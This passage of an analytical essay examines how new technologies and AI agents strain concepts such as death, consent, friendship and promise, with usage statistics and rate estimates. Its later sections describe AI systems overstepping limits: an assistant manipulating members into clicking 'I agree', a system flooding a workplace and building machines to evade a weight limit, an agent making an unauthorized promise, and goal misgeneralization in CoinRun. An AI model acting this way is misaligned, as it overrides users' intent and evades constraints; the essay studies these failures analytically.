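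People can repair a concept much faster when less depends on it. Marchiori and Scharp describe how astronomers found large numbers of Pluto-like objects in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which threatened to add many new planets. In 2006 astronomers voted on a new definition, and Pluto became a dwarf planet. Ordinary speakers needed no vote to deal with Facebook "friends". They let the word have two senses, as Shapiro and Roberts would expect, and few people now confuse them. Nobody's inheritance or medical treatment depended on the answer in these cases, and people who kept using the old sense did little harm.

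### Would copying be harder to repair?

The ventilator, the aeroplane and Bitcoin each mainly strained one concept, and people had decades to respond. Copying a person would strain "me", "die", "my wife", "consent", "debt" and "vote" all at once. Marchiori and Scharp describe how disruption spreads through related concepts. For example, a robot that makes people unsure what a person is may also make them unsure what an agent is, and then who is responsible for what the robot does.

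A concept's connections to other concepts don't necessarily make it slow to repair, though. Death is also connected to marriage, insurance, inheritance and constitutional rights, and a single rule about when doctors may declare someone dead resolved the problem for all of them at once. A legislature could try the same with copying by declaring, for example, that every running emulation is a separate legal person from the moment it starts.

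This rule would tell a court which emulation to punish for a theft committed after the copying, but it would also give each emulation a vote, so people could gain votes by copying themselves. Treating all the emulations of one woman as one legal person would prevent this, but it would also send all of them to prison for a crime that one committed. Lawmakers could set different rules for crime, voting and property, as they already do for companies, which can own land but can't vote. Those rules took a long time to work out for companies, and the rules for emulations would have to be consistent with each other.

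Emulations would also want to vote and sue over the definitions that affect them, which patients with no brain function didn't do when ventilators called the definition of death into question. Before a legislature could decide whether emulations may vote, someone would have to decide whether they could vote in the election that chose the legislature. Existing voters have extended the vote to excluded groups before, so this isn't impossible, but the process has usually been slow and bitter.

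The best reply is that people could start the repair early. Hopster and Löhr point out that philosophers are already arguing about robot love before anybody has built a convincing robot lover. Legislatures could likewise pass a law on copying before anyone has a scan. Uploading is probably a decade or more away even on fast timelines, so there is time to try. But the record isn't encouraging, since Parliament took 17 years over digital property while millions of people were buying it. A law written in advance would also have open texture. For example, it might cover one emulation becoming two but not two emulations merging into one.

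### Hanson's society of copies

Robin Hanson is more optimistic in *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts an economy run mostly by brain emulations, or "ems". Most ems would be copies of a few hundred highly productive people, and they would constantly make short-lived copies of themselves. An em with a dull afternoon's work to do might make a copy to do it and then end the copy. To a reader today this sounds like killing someone. Hanson expects ems to think of it more as people think of a party they can't remember the next morning. They would have grown used to copying, and those who found it horrifying would have made few copies of themselves, so most of the population would descend from people who didn't mind.

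This is a real form of repair. If nearly all ems use "die" in the same way and know what follows from it, the word has a settled use among them, whatever philosophers think of it. Custom could also form quickly. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would gain thirty years of experience in about eleven days.

However, his argument assumes that there are a great many ems and that they live mostly among themselves. The chip estimates discussed earlier allow only a few thousand ems in the near future, running at perhaps five times human speed. At that speed, they would gain thirty years of experience in six calendar years. They would spend much of that time dealing with banks, courts and relatives who had never been copied, and their customs wouldn't bind Ana's daughter.

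Selection also works differently from persuasion. In Hanson's society, the question "will I survive this?" stops causing trouble partly because the people most troubled by it leave few copies. An assistant can learn from this what its em users mean by "die", but not what Ana meant when she gave her instructions as a living woman who had never met an em.

### Comparing the two speeds

A simple formula shows how repair time affects the number of concepts that are broken at once. If $a$ important concepts break each year and each takes $T$ years to repair, then in the long run the number still unrepaired is

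$$U = a \times T$$

Suppose that one important concept breaks every ten years (an invented rate) and that repair takes 25 years, as it did for death. Two or three concepts would then be broken at any time, which people can live with. If a century of such changes arrived in one decade, ten concepts would break, and none of them would be repaired by the end of it. With the one or two left over from before, people would have eleven or twelve broken concepts to deal with. To keep the number at two or three during that decade, they would have to repair each concept in two and a half years.

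AI might help with that by drafting statutes, searching for contradictions between them and working out how each proposal would affect a thousand imaginary families. But the committee on the definition of death already had enough drafting help and expertise. It stopped because the states would probably not have agreed. Faster drafting would have led to the same deadlock sooner, unless AI also helped the two sides find terms they could accept.

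The number of people affected depends on how quickly the technology spreads during the wait. Suppose one person in a million meets a new kind of case in its first year, and the number doubles every year. After 11 years, the time it took an English judge to rule on Bitcoin, about 0.2% of people would have met it. After 17 years, 13% would have. If the number quadrupled every year, the case would reach everybody in about ten years, before the first influential answer in any of the three histories. Software can spread that fast, but artificial wombs and brain scanners probably can't.

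If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion, most people will meet a new case only after somebody has settled it, and unresolved cases will stay rare. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, people will repair concepts more slowly than technology breaks them, and unresolved cases could be common for a decade or several, though not forever. Either way, the easy repairs will come first. People will soon know what to call a replica of their mother, and most everyday requests that mention one will cause no difficulty. Questions about who is dead, who inherits and who has a vote will probably stay open longest, because the losing side has the most reason to keep fighting over them.

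## Which cases do assistants already meet, and how often?

An AI replica of a dead man has already addressed a court. Another driver shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona in 2021. At the driver's sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which a replica of his face and voice forgave the killer. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She wasn't ready to forgive the man herself, but she believed her brother would have.

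Pelkey didn't say those words, and nobody who knew how the family had made the video had reason to think he did. People could be unsure whether he would have forgiven the man, but that is a question about his character, which his sister could answer better than most people. An assistant asked to "write what my brother would have said" faces the same ordinary uncertainty, and it can write the speech as long as it makes clear that the speech is a guess.

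It is harder to say whether he consented. Pelkey died a year before ChatGPT came out. Suppose a relative of someone like him tells an assistant, "Don't do anything with his recordings that he wouldn't have agreed to." Suppose also that this person happily let people film him at parties but disliked people speaking for him. If everything the family knows about him fits "he would have agreed" as well as "he would have refused", the relative's instruction has broken down, because he can't be asked.

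Lawmakers have mostly avoided this question by leaving the decision to heirs or executors. Since January 2025, California has required the consent of a dead celebrity's heirs for a digital replica in a film or recording. In December 2025, New York passed a law requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses. Under these laws, a film studio knows whom to ask, but not what the dead person wanted. The laws also hardly affect a son who makes a replica of his mother to talk to at home, because he isn't selling anything and California's law covers only people whose likeness had commercial value.

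### Replicas of living users

A replica of a living person can be checked against the original. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes DigiDan, a language model that researchers trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett, then still alive, answered the same questions as the model, and Lang reports that readers couldn't reliably tell the answers apart. That overstates the model's success a little, because experts on Dennett, choosing among five answers, picked his about half the time, when guessing would have been right one time in five. But the experts were wrong often enough that the model's answers could cause trouble if somebody quoted them as Dennett's.

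Lang is mainly interested in replicas of ordinary users, which he thinks could help AI advisers give people advice that is good by their own standards. The adviser would interview the user, perhaps study their online behaviour, and then build one model that imitates the user as they are now and another that represents the person they hope to become. For each question, the adviser would look for the reply most likely to bring the first model closer to the second.

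Lang's example is a user who asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked. Suppose the user has been trying to become a vegetarian. If they want the meat only because they are hungry and it smells good, this is a lapse, and their aim is still settled. If they have stopped believing in vegetarianism, their aim is settled too, but it has changed. An adviser could easily confuse the two, but that would be a mistake about a fact. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between a user's earlier and later values the Anchoring Problem.

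He also notes that a person's idea of who they want to be may be incomplete or contradictory. "Help me become the person I want to be" would then have no definite content, and no amount of data about the user would supply it. This is the case in his account that comes closest to breakdown, and it doesn't depend on new technology, because people have always had muddled ambitions. The adviser only makes the muddle matter more, because it has to base a reply on the ambition.

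Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser points out where the user's behaviour departs from their stated values, and the user decides whether to change the behaviour or the values. This might often produce an answer that didn't exist before. So the share of failures that asking can't resolve depends on how long the conversation lasts, and stopping after one clarifying question may make breakdown look more common than it is. The adviser's questions could also push the user towards one answer, which would be hard to distinguish from helping them find it.

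### Who promised?

In May 2025 the chief executives of Klarna and Zoom used AI avatars to present part of their companies' results. This caused little conceptual difficulty, because an avatar that reads out remarks its owner has approved does roughly what a press officer does.

An agent that decides what to say is a better test. Suppose Dev tells his assistant, "Find me a used car for under £8,000 and agree a price." The assistant exchanges messages with a dealer's software and accepts an offer of £7,600 while Dev is asleep. He has probably bought a car. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, already allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did.

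Courts have also been unwilling to treat software as a separate party. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a grieving customer about refunds, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

A newer dispute is about whether an agent may use its user's permissions. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser, Comet, could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon argued that the agent should identify itself and needed Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the same permissions as the user. However the courts decide, no concept has broken down in this case, because each company has a clear view of whether the agent counts as the customer,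 and a customer who asks Comet to buy shampoo has a clear wish.

Promises outside the law come closer. Suppose Dev also tells his assistant, "Sort things out with my sister." The assistant writes to her and, to help make peace, says that Dev will come for Christmas. When he finds out, he may feel both that he never promised anything and that staying home would break his word. The law of agency doesn't help him, because his sister isn't going to sue. If he still feels both after thinking about it, his concept of a promise leads to conflicting answers.

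The assistant could have prevented this by asking Dev before it mentioned Christmas, so a cautious agent should meet few such cases. The problem will grow if people use agents to deal with other people's agents. Two agents negotiating may exchange hundreds of small assurances in a minute, and their owners can't approve each one.

### Can a person be cruel to a chatbot?

On 8 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a rule against abuse of its Claude models. The rule is part of its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which mostly concerns familiar subjects such as weapons, surveillance and elections. It bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases where a user is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The rule took effect on 12 November and doesn't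 apply to ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or testing and research.

Claude enforces the rule by ending the conversation, which some Claude models have been able to do since August 2025. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often this happens. Such figures would be one of the few direct counts of cases where a disputed concept affects what an assistant does.

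The best-known critic of this approach is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft. Suleyman (2026) makes three objections in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*. First, he argues that Anthropic's evidence is circular. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have and which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman argues that if Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, it is repeating its training, so its words aren't evidence of anything. Second, he objects that Anthropic teaches Claude to imitate human traits, which makes it look as if it had a self with a welfare to protect. Third, he thinks consciousness probably depends on biology, because it evolved to keep living bodies alive.

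The circularity argument convincingly shows that a user can't find out whether they are hurting Claude by asking it. But it doesn't show that they aren't hurting Claude, because a conscious being trained on the same document might say the same thing. Suleyman tries to fill that gap with an argument from biology, but he concedes that the science isn't settled, so his argument supports "probably not conscious" better than his opening statement that "AIs are not conscious". He worries most about safety. He argues, as he did again on a podcast covered by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), that an AI system that believes it has rights would be much harder to control. That risk could be a good reason to train models differently even if they are conscious.

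Most of this dispute is about a fact. Anthropic and Suleyman could both define cruelty as needlessly making something suffer and still disagree about whether Claude can suffer. "Cruel" is harder to apply for a user who also uses it for people who enjoy tormenting things, whether or not the things feel anything. Until recently the two uses rarely conflicted, because nearly everything that cried out when tormented could suffer. Now a man can spend an evening making a chatbot beg. One friend may think he has hurt nobody, and another that he has been cruel anyway. A third may think both and be unable to say whether it was cruelty. Only the third friend's concept is broken, and the ban can work without settling whether the man was cruel, because "sustained", "needless" and "no discernible purpose" cover the same behavior under either use of the word.

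### What is "the model"?

A person who wants to protect an AI system, or who misses one, also has to know which thing they mean. They could mean the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, which can run in millions of conversations at once. They could also mean one conversation, with its own history, or the character that users recognise in all of them, such as Claude's manner and opinions.

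| Event | If it is the weights | If it is one conversation | If it is the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user closes a chat for good | Nothing is lost | It has ended | It appears in other chats |
| A company withdraws a model but keeps the file | It survives, unused | Its conversations stop | It may survive in the next model |
| A company moves a companion's memories to a new model | The old one stays behind | It may continue | It survives if the new model behaves similarly |
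| Claude ends an abusive chat | It escapes one user | It has ended | It escapes one user |

In the last row, if the being that deserves protection is the conversation, then Claude oddly protects that being by ending it. Ending the conversation might still be kind, but a user who thinks this way would also have to believe that people end a huge number of beings every day by closing browser tabs.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 shows the same ambiguity. When the company retired the model, it held what it called a retirement interview to learn the model's preferences. According to Suleyman, Opus 3 said it would like to keep sharing its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a blog. So the model is retired but still publishes. Its weights and character seem to have survived, but most people lost access to it.

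Kulveit (2025) warns in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* against choosing an answer by analogy with people. An AI system doesn't need a sense of self tied to one running instance, or a human-style fear of death, but it may acquire both because people model it on themselves. This makes it harder to notice when a concept has broken down. If a company trains a model to speak as though each conversation were a life, users will hear a confident answer to a question that the facts may not settle.

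People can miss an AI system without having any theory of what it is. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT, many users complained that they had lost a friend. They wanted the old model back in the menu, a wish clear enough that the company could tell whether it had met it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. By the time the company announced the model's retirement in January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which probably meant hundreds of thousands of people.

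Friendship can be less clear. Suppose Ruth, who lives alone, tells her assistant, "Make sure I talk to a friend every day." If she has talked only to the assistant that day, it has to decide whether to suggest that she call someone. It should ask what she meant, and most people would probably have an answer. But Ruth might say on a good day that she meant people, and on a bad day that the assistant is her best friend. If neither answer is a passing mood, an instruction that the assistant has to apply every evening has broken down.

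### What the usage studies counted

Large studies of assistant use give some idea of how common such conversations are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, with one message taken from each. No researcher read any of the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

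Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% told ChatGPT to do something, and 11% expressed a thought or feeling without asking for anything. Requests to do something matter most here because the assistant has to act on some reading of the request, whereas when a user only asks for advice, it can set out several readings and let the user choose.

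OpenAI now updates such figures regularly in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviewed all 24 of its spreadsheets, which cover a million messages a month. The share of messages about work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and help with programming, mathematics and data fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. People aged 65 and over tripled their share, but only to 2.7%. Requests about work and programming rarely depend on what "me" or "die" means, and older people have more reason to ask about wills and medical instructions. The mix of requests is therefore probably moving slowly towards those where a breakdown in these concepts could matter.

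Findings on Claude are similar for private life but different for work. In June 2025 Anthropic reported, from a starting sample of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, that 2.9% were mainly for emotional support, advice or company, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. Chatterji and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that 33% of work-related Claude conversations were about programming, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. The percentages have different bases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that concepts would break down less often per message in an assistant used mostly for code.

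Some published estimates are far higher. One ranking of AI uses in 2025 put therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues think they ranked so high because the ranking's author collected examples from online forums and articles. People are more likely to write about a chatbot comforting them than about one shortening an email, so a collection of striking stories would also exaggerate how often concepts break down.

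None of these studies has a category for concept breakdown. Ruth's instruction might be classified under relationships, a speech for a dead brother under personal writing or fiction, and Ana's savings instruction under practical guidance. Adding a category wouldn't be enough, because breakdown depends on what the person would say about the case if it were described differently or raised on another day, and one message doesn't show that.

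Rare cases are also hard to count statistically. Suppose the true rate were one message in a million. A monthly sample of a million messages would contain one case on average, and more than a third of the samples would contain none. If the classifier were wrong about only one message in a thousand, it would also flag about 1,000 messages in which no concept had broken down. Somebody would have to read the flagged messages to find the real case, and the privacy rules of these studies forbid that.

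The samples leave out some of the people most likely to have unusual problems. They exclude users under 18, business accounts, people who have opted out of sharing their data for training, deleted conversations and, in the newer data, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user who asks a painful question about a dead parent, for example, may well delete the chat. The figures are good evidence about what most adults ask ChatGPT, but they can't set a useful upper limit on rates as low as one in a million.

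A better study would recruit users who have an AI replica of a relative, an AI companion, or an agent with access to their accounts. Researchers could collect the instructions these users have given and ask how each applies to difficult cases, using several wordings a few weeks apart. If 1,000 people answered and 50 gave conflicting answers that they couldn't reconcile when shown the conflict, that would be the first real estimate of the share of people in these groups whose instructions fail. The usage data could then supply the number of people in each group.

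### Do assistants ask?

The effect of a breakdown depends partly on whether the assistant notices it. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared conversations between people with logs of people using chatbots, and found that the chatbots were three times less likely to start a clarification. Those logs came from older models, and today's assistants may ask more. But there is good reason for any assistant to ask rarely, since most requests are clear and needless questions annoy users. Training an assistant not to interrupt people about hotel bookings may also make it less likely to ask Ruth what she means by "friend".

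An assistant's reading of a new case may also depend on how the user describes it. A researcher could easily test this with Bernard Williams's method, by putting the gentle description of Ana's scan in one prompt and the brutal one in another, and checking whether the assistant pays the daughter in both. If it pays only after the brutal one, the outcome depends on the user's wording. If it pays in both, its reading is consistent, though not necessarily the same as Ana's. The test would be more informative with cases that are possible now, such as a promise made by an agent, because the researcher could compare the assistant's answers with those of the people involved.

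### Five thousand cases a day

In the absence of a measured rate, a simple illustration shows what different rates would mean. Suppose a billion people each make five requests a day, and a concept breaks down in one request per million. There would be

$$10^9 \times 5 \times 10^{-6} = 5{,}000\ \text{cases a day}$$

A user makes 1,825 requests a year, so at this rate they would meet a case about once every 550 years. About nine in ten people would never meet one in sixty years of using an assistant.

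The volumes in this illustration are realistic. Chatterji and colleagues report that in mid-2025 ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, or 3.7 each. In July 2026 OpenAI announced more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) gives a newer company figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. If each still sends 3.7 messages a day, the daily total is about 4.4 billion.

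| Assumed rate of breakdown | Cases a day on ChatGPT | An average user meets one every |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 440,000 | 7 years |
| One in 100,000 | 44,000 | 74 years |
| One in a million | 4,400 | 740 years |
| One in 10 million | 440 | 7,400 years |

People may send more messages than they did in 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere* reports that, according to OpenAI, people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they do at first. If the average had risen by as much, people would send about 6.7 billion messages a day, and a rate of one in a million would give 6,700 cases a day. The assumed rate has a much larger effect, because nobody knows whether it is nearer to one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, and the first would give a thousand times as many cases as the second.

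The topic shares can at least show what a given rate implies. If 1.9% of messages are still about relationships and personal reflection, that is about 84 million a day. One case per million messages overall would require only one in 19,000 of these to involve a breakdown, even if no other messages did. That doesn't seem high for messages about a companion, a dead parent or a promise made by an agent. But most relationship messages are probably about ordinary quarrels with living people, in which everybody knows what the words mean. A rate above one in 100,000 would require more than about one in 1,900 relationship messages to involve a breakdown, or many cases elsewhere, which is hard to believe at present.

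Messages are also an imperfect unit for counting these cases. Many messages only continue an earlier request, such as "10 more" in an example from Chatterji and colleagues, so there are fewer requests than messages. But one message to an agent can lead to hours of work and dozens of decisions. Ruth's instruction is a single message that causes a problem every day. As people give assistants more standing instructions, message counts will be a worse measure of how often an assistant has to decide what somebody meant.

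The average in the table doesn't describe a typical user either. Cases are more likely to be concentrated in a small group than spread evenly, because people who have an AI companion or a replica of a relative meet the same difficulty repeatedly. If all 4,400 daily cases fell on one user in a thousand, those 1.2 million people would each meet one about every nine months, and nobody else would meet any. A survey of ordinary users could then find that almost nobody has noticed a problem, even though a million people have it regularly.

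### One model, one policy

By the table's figures, a user would meet one case in 740 years and can sensibly ignore the subject. The company that trains the model can't ignore it, because its model has to respond to thousands of cases a day.

Before assistants, many different people judged such cases. Imagine that 10,000 people a year discover that an agent has promised something on their behalf, and each asks a friend whether they are bound. If the friends were evenly split and answered independently, the number of people told they were bound would almost certainly fall between 4,850 and 5,150. If all 10,000 instead asked the same assistant, and its training happened to favour one answer, either all of them or none of them would be told they were bound. That answer may have come from the texts used in training, or from a few raters who preferred one kind of reply, without anyone at the company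 having thought about promises.

Real friends don't answer independently, since they grew up with similar customs, and a model's replies vary with the wording, what it remembers about the user, and chance. Several companies also have large assistants. These differences weaken the effect but don't remove it. Personalisation helps less than it seems to, because in a true breakdown everything the assistant can learn from the user's history fits both readings, so its training determines which one it uses.

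A single policy document written by Anthropic shapes Claude's answer when a user asks whether it minds being insulted. If Microsoft follows Suleyman's advice, its assistant will tell the same user that it has no feelings. The answer will then depend on which app the user opened, and millions of people who use the same app will get much the same answer.

A single policy has advantages too. People with the same problem get the same treatment, and a company can examine one model's behaviour far more easily than the private advice of 10,000 friends. Before releasing a model, it could describe the Christmas promise in hundreds of ways, see which reading the model usually chooses, and train it to ask instead. At 4,400 cases a day, a week of this work would affect about 1.6 million cases in the following year, so it could be worth doing even though almost no individual user will ever meet the problem.

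A bad policy spreads just as easily, and a company can change its policy without meaning to. If a new model treats an AI companion as a friend and the old one didn't, Ruth's assistant will stop suggesting that she ring somebody, and so will the assistants of everyone else who gave the same instruction.

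## Could AI systems make unusual cases common by their own actions?

Unusual cases could come from companion apps and brain scanners, but an AI system could also produce them itself during an ordinary task, even in a chat window. It could search through so many ways of carrying out a request that it ends up with one the user's words don't clearly cover. It could also influence people so skilfully that they can't say whether a decision was their own.

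### Searching until the words stop fitting

Suppose a housing association tells its AI assistant, "Get as many members as possible to consent to the new rules." An employee would write a letter, and perhaps a reminder. The assistant could compare ten million combinations of wording, layout and timing, and choose the one it predicts will get the most clicks on "I agree".

A person who consents has usually understood the question, felt free to refuse, and said yes. The winning combination might be to ask people late in the evening, after two reassuring messages, when they will say yes to something they have half understood. It is much less clear whether they have consented than if they had been asked in an ordinary letter.

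Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the general pattern in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016. He argues that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one, either a very odd example of what they had in mind or not an example at all.

*Edge instantiation* illustrates this with an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with smiley faces the size of molecules. This strange result follows from maximising the number of faces, since the system can make more of them if each one is smaller. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point more generally, writing that a system that maximises some features of a solution tends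 to push the features nobody mentioned to extreme values.

A simple calculation shows how much searching can change the frequency of such cases. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all possible campaigns fall on the border of "consent", and that any of these would get more clicks than any ordinary campaign. If the assistant compares $n$ campaigns drawn at random and picks the one with the most clicks, the chance that it picks a borderline one is

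$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at one in a million (an invented figure), the results are:

| Campaigns compared | Chance of choosing a borderline one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

An assistant that picked a campaign without looking at the clicks would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking a borderline one, however many it considered. Picking the most-clicked of many campaigns can therefore raise the share of requests in which a concept fails from almost none to almost all, even though neither the technology in the world nor the user has changed. This depends on borderline campaigns getting the most clicks. That is plausible when the concept is consent, because mild pressure works, but much less plausible for "find me a quiet hotel", where the best-scoring hotel is probably just quiet.

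Many of the best-known examples of extreme solutions do not involve concept breakdown, though. In one, a user asks an AI system to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and the system floods the workplace. If the user forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the rest. If it gets full marks for a full cauldron and no credit for extra water, it may still keep refilling the cauldron to raise the chance that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%. The system has badly failed to do what the user wanted, and anyone who saw the flood would clearly recognize that the user had not asked for it.

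A slightly closer example is Yudkowsky's argument about paperclips. As Carlsmith describes it, Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't even build a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, because its search would lead it to boundary cases that it counts as paperclips and people don't. If the designers made it ask them about each object, it would find boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". This is a mismatch between the system's concept and the human one, which could be perfectly clear. But a search that leads to the edge of a concept will often find cases where people are torn too, as some members of the housing association might be about their own late-night clicks.

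### Red, smooth or both

The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a more general version of this problem "model splintering". It happens when people or AI systems move from one imperfect picture of the world to another, and a goal they expressed in the old picture no longer has a definite meaning in the new one.

Armstrong borrows a toy example from Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object: "rubes", which are red, smooth cubes, and "bleggs", which are blue, furry eggs. A robot has to count the rubes. It could count the red objects, $R$, or the smooth ones, $M$, or use any weighted average of the two:

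$$\text{count} = a \times R + (1 - a) \times M$$

where $a$ is anything from 0 to 1. As long as every red object is smooth and every smooth object is red, $R$ and $M$ are equal and the choice of $a$ makes no difference. Then a red, furry egg arrives. It adds one to $R$ and nothing to $M$, so it counts as exactly $a$ of a rube, and no object the robot has handled before favours one value of $a$ over another.

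People have had similar trouble with their own values. Armstrong gives the historical example of honour, which was once a fairly clear concept but now covers several ideas that often conflict. He expects the same to happen to happiness if people can be uploaded or can modify their brains.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the interviewer asks whether the idea covers only discoveries about how the world works, or also ordinary moves to a slightly different place. Armstrong answers that they lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology, like the one that crashed Wei Dai's robot, at one end. Sometimes a concept can be extended to the new case in one clear way, and sometimes in several. This suggests that small splinterings are far more common than dramatic ones, but that many of the small ones cause no trouble, just as most people who first saw an electric car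 had no difficulty calling it a car.

Armstrong also distinguishes wishes that only need more detail, which an AI system can ask for, from wishes that are fundamentally underdefined. Wishes of the second kind are cases of concept breakdown.

### The coin and the wall

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how an AI system can behave when two goals fit everything it has learned. The game's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an AI agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In tests on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging competently.

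Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Getting the coin and reaching the wall had always gone together, like red and smooth, so the agent earned the same reward whichever one it pursued.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps of training. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent heading for the wall will run into many coins on its way, so someone who saw only the trained agent's success rate could easily think it was trying to get the coin and was rather bad at it.

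More varied training helped a great deal. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went for the coin wherever it was in the level. The 2023 researchers instead let their agent keep learning in the test levels without rewards, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

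Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the most recent results, from a 2026 experiment in which the CoinRun agent could ask for help by handing control to a mentor for the rest of a level. The aim was to score well while asking as rarely as possible. By the end of training, the agent was collecting the coin about 95% of the time, so it needed help mainly when the coin had moved.

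The researchers tested several methods of deciding when to ask against a baseline that asked at random at the start of a level. Some of the more sophisticated methods, which try to detect situations unlike the training data, did no better than the random baseline. Plaut suggests these methods weren't designed to detect something as subtle as a small yellow object in a new place.

One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step. This works because an agent that gets the coin quickly finishes the level before it is likely to ask, while one stuck at the wall takes more steps and so becomes increasingly likely to have asked. Plaut points out that the method succeeds only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An assistant couldn't rely on it if it might do harm before asking, for example by emailing 5,000 members.

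The researchers in these experiments knew exactly what a coin was, so no human concept broke down. The results are evidence about how well an assistant would notice a breakdown, which affects how many breakdowns it can resolve by asking a question. An assistant that doesn't recognise a new case won't ask about it, even if its user would gladly answer. CoinRun agents are also very simple. An assistant's training data, which includes a large share of everything people have written, covers "consent" in far more varied settings than the agent's training covered the coin, and the 20% result suggests that even moderate variety can help a lot.

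Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Its designers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything, especially things that don't exist yet. In CoinRun, the researchers had to move the coin by hand, but a system that searches as widely as the housing association's assistant could find unfamiliar cases on its own.

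### How hard will an assistant push?

Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation drives concepts towards strange cases, but thinks people often draw too strong a conclusion from this. A concept only has to hold up under as much optimisation as a particular AI system, at its actual level of ability, will apply.

He also argues that an AI system need not maximise the things it cares about. A system that tries to be as honest as possible might be drawn to peculiar cases of honesty, but one that just avoids lying while it does something else has much less reason to look for them. Similarly, if the association had written, "Tell the members about the new rules, and count only those who have clearly agreed", consent would have limited what the assistant could do instead of being the quantity it had to increase.

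Limits also have borderline cases, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A system with a strong incentive to get something just beyond a limit may find the nearest option that the limit doesn't quite exclude, as happened with the machines that got round the 50-kilogram rule. The wording "clearly agreed" therefore helps most if the assistant has no strong incentive to get a high number.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith also draws an analogy with image classifiers. Researchers can construct pictures that fool a classifier but wouldn't fool a person, so the classifier's concept of a cat is not quite ours. Classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use, even on photographs unlike those in their training data. He thinks that if AI safety researchers treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment isn't going well, they should treat good behaviour there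 as evidence that it is.

Yudkowsky suggests, in effect, that good behaviour may last only until a system has more options. According to *Edge instantiation*, an AI system that values smiles might make people happy in the ordinary way while it is weak, then make molecule-sized smiling faces instead once it can. Even a system that only looks for a good enough solution may choose an extreme one if a step in its reasoning favours extremes, for instance to save disk space.

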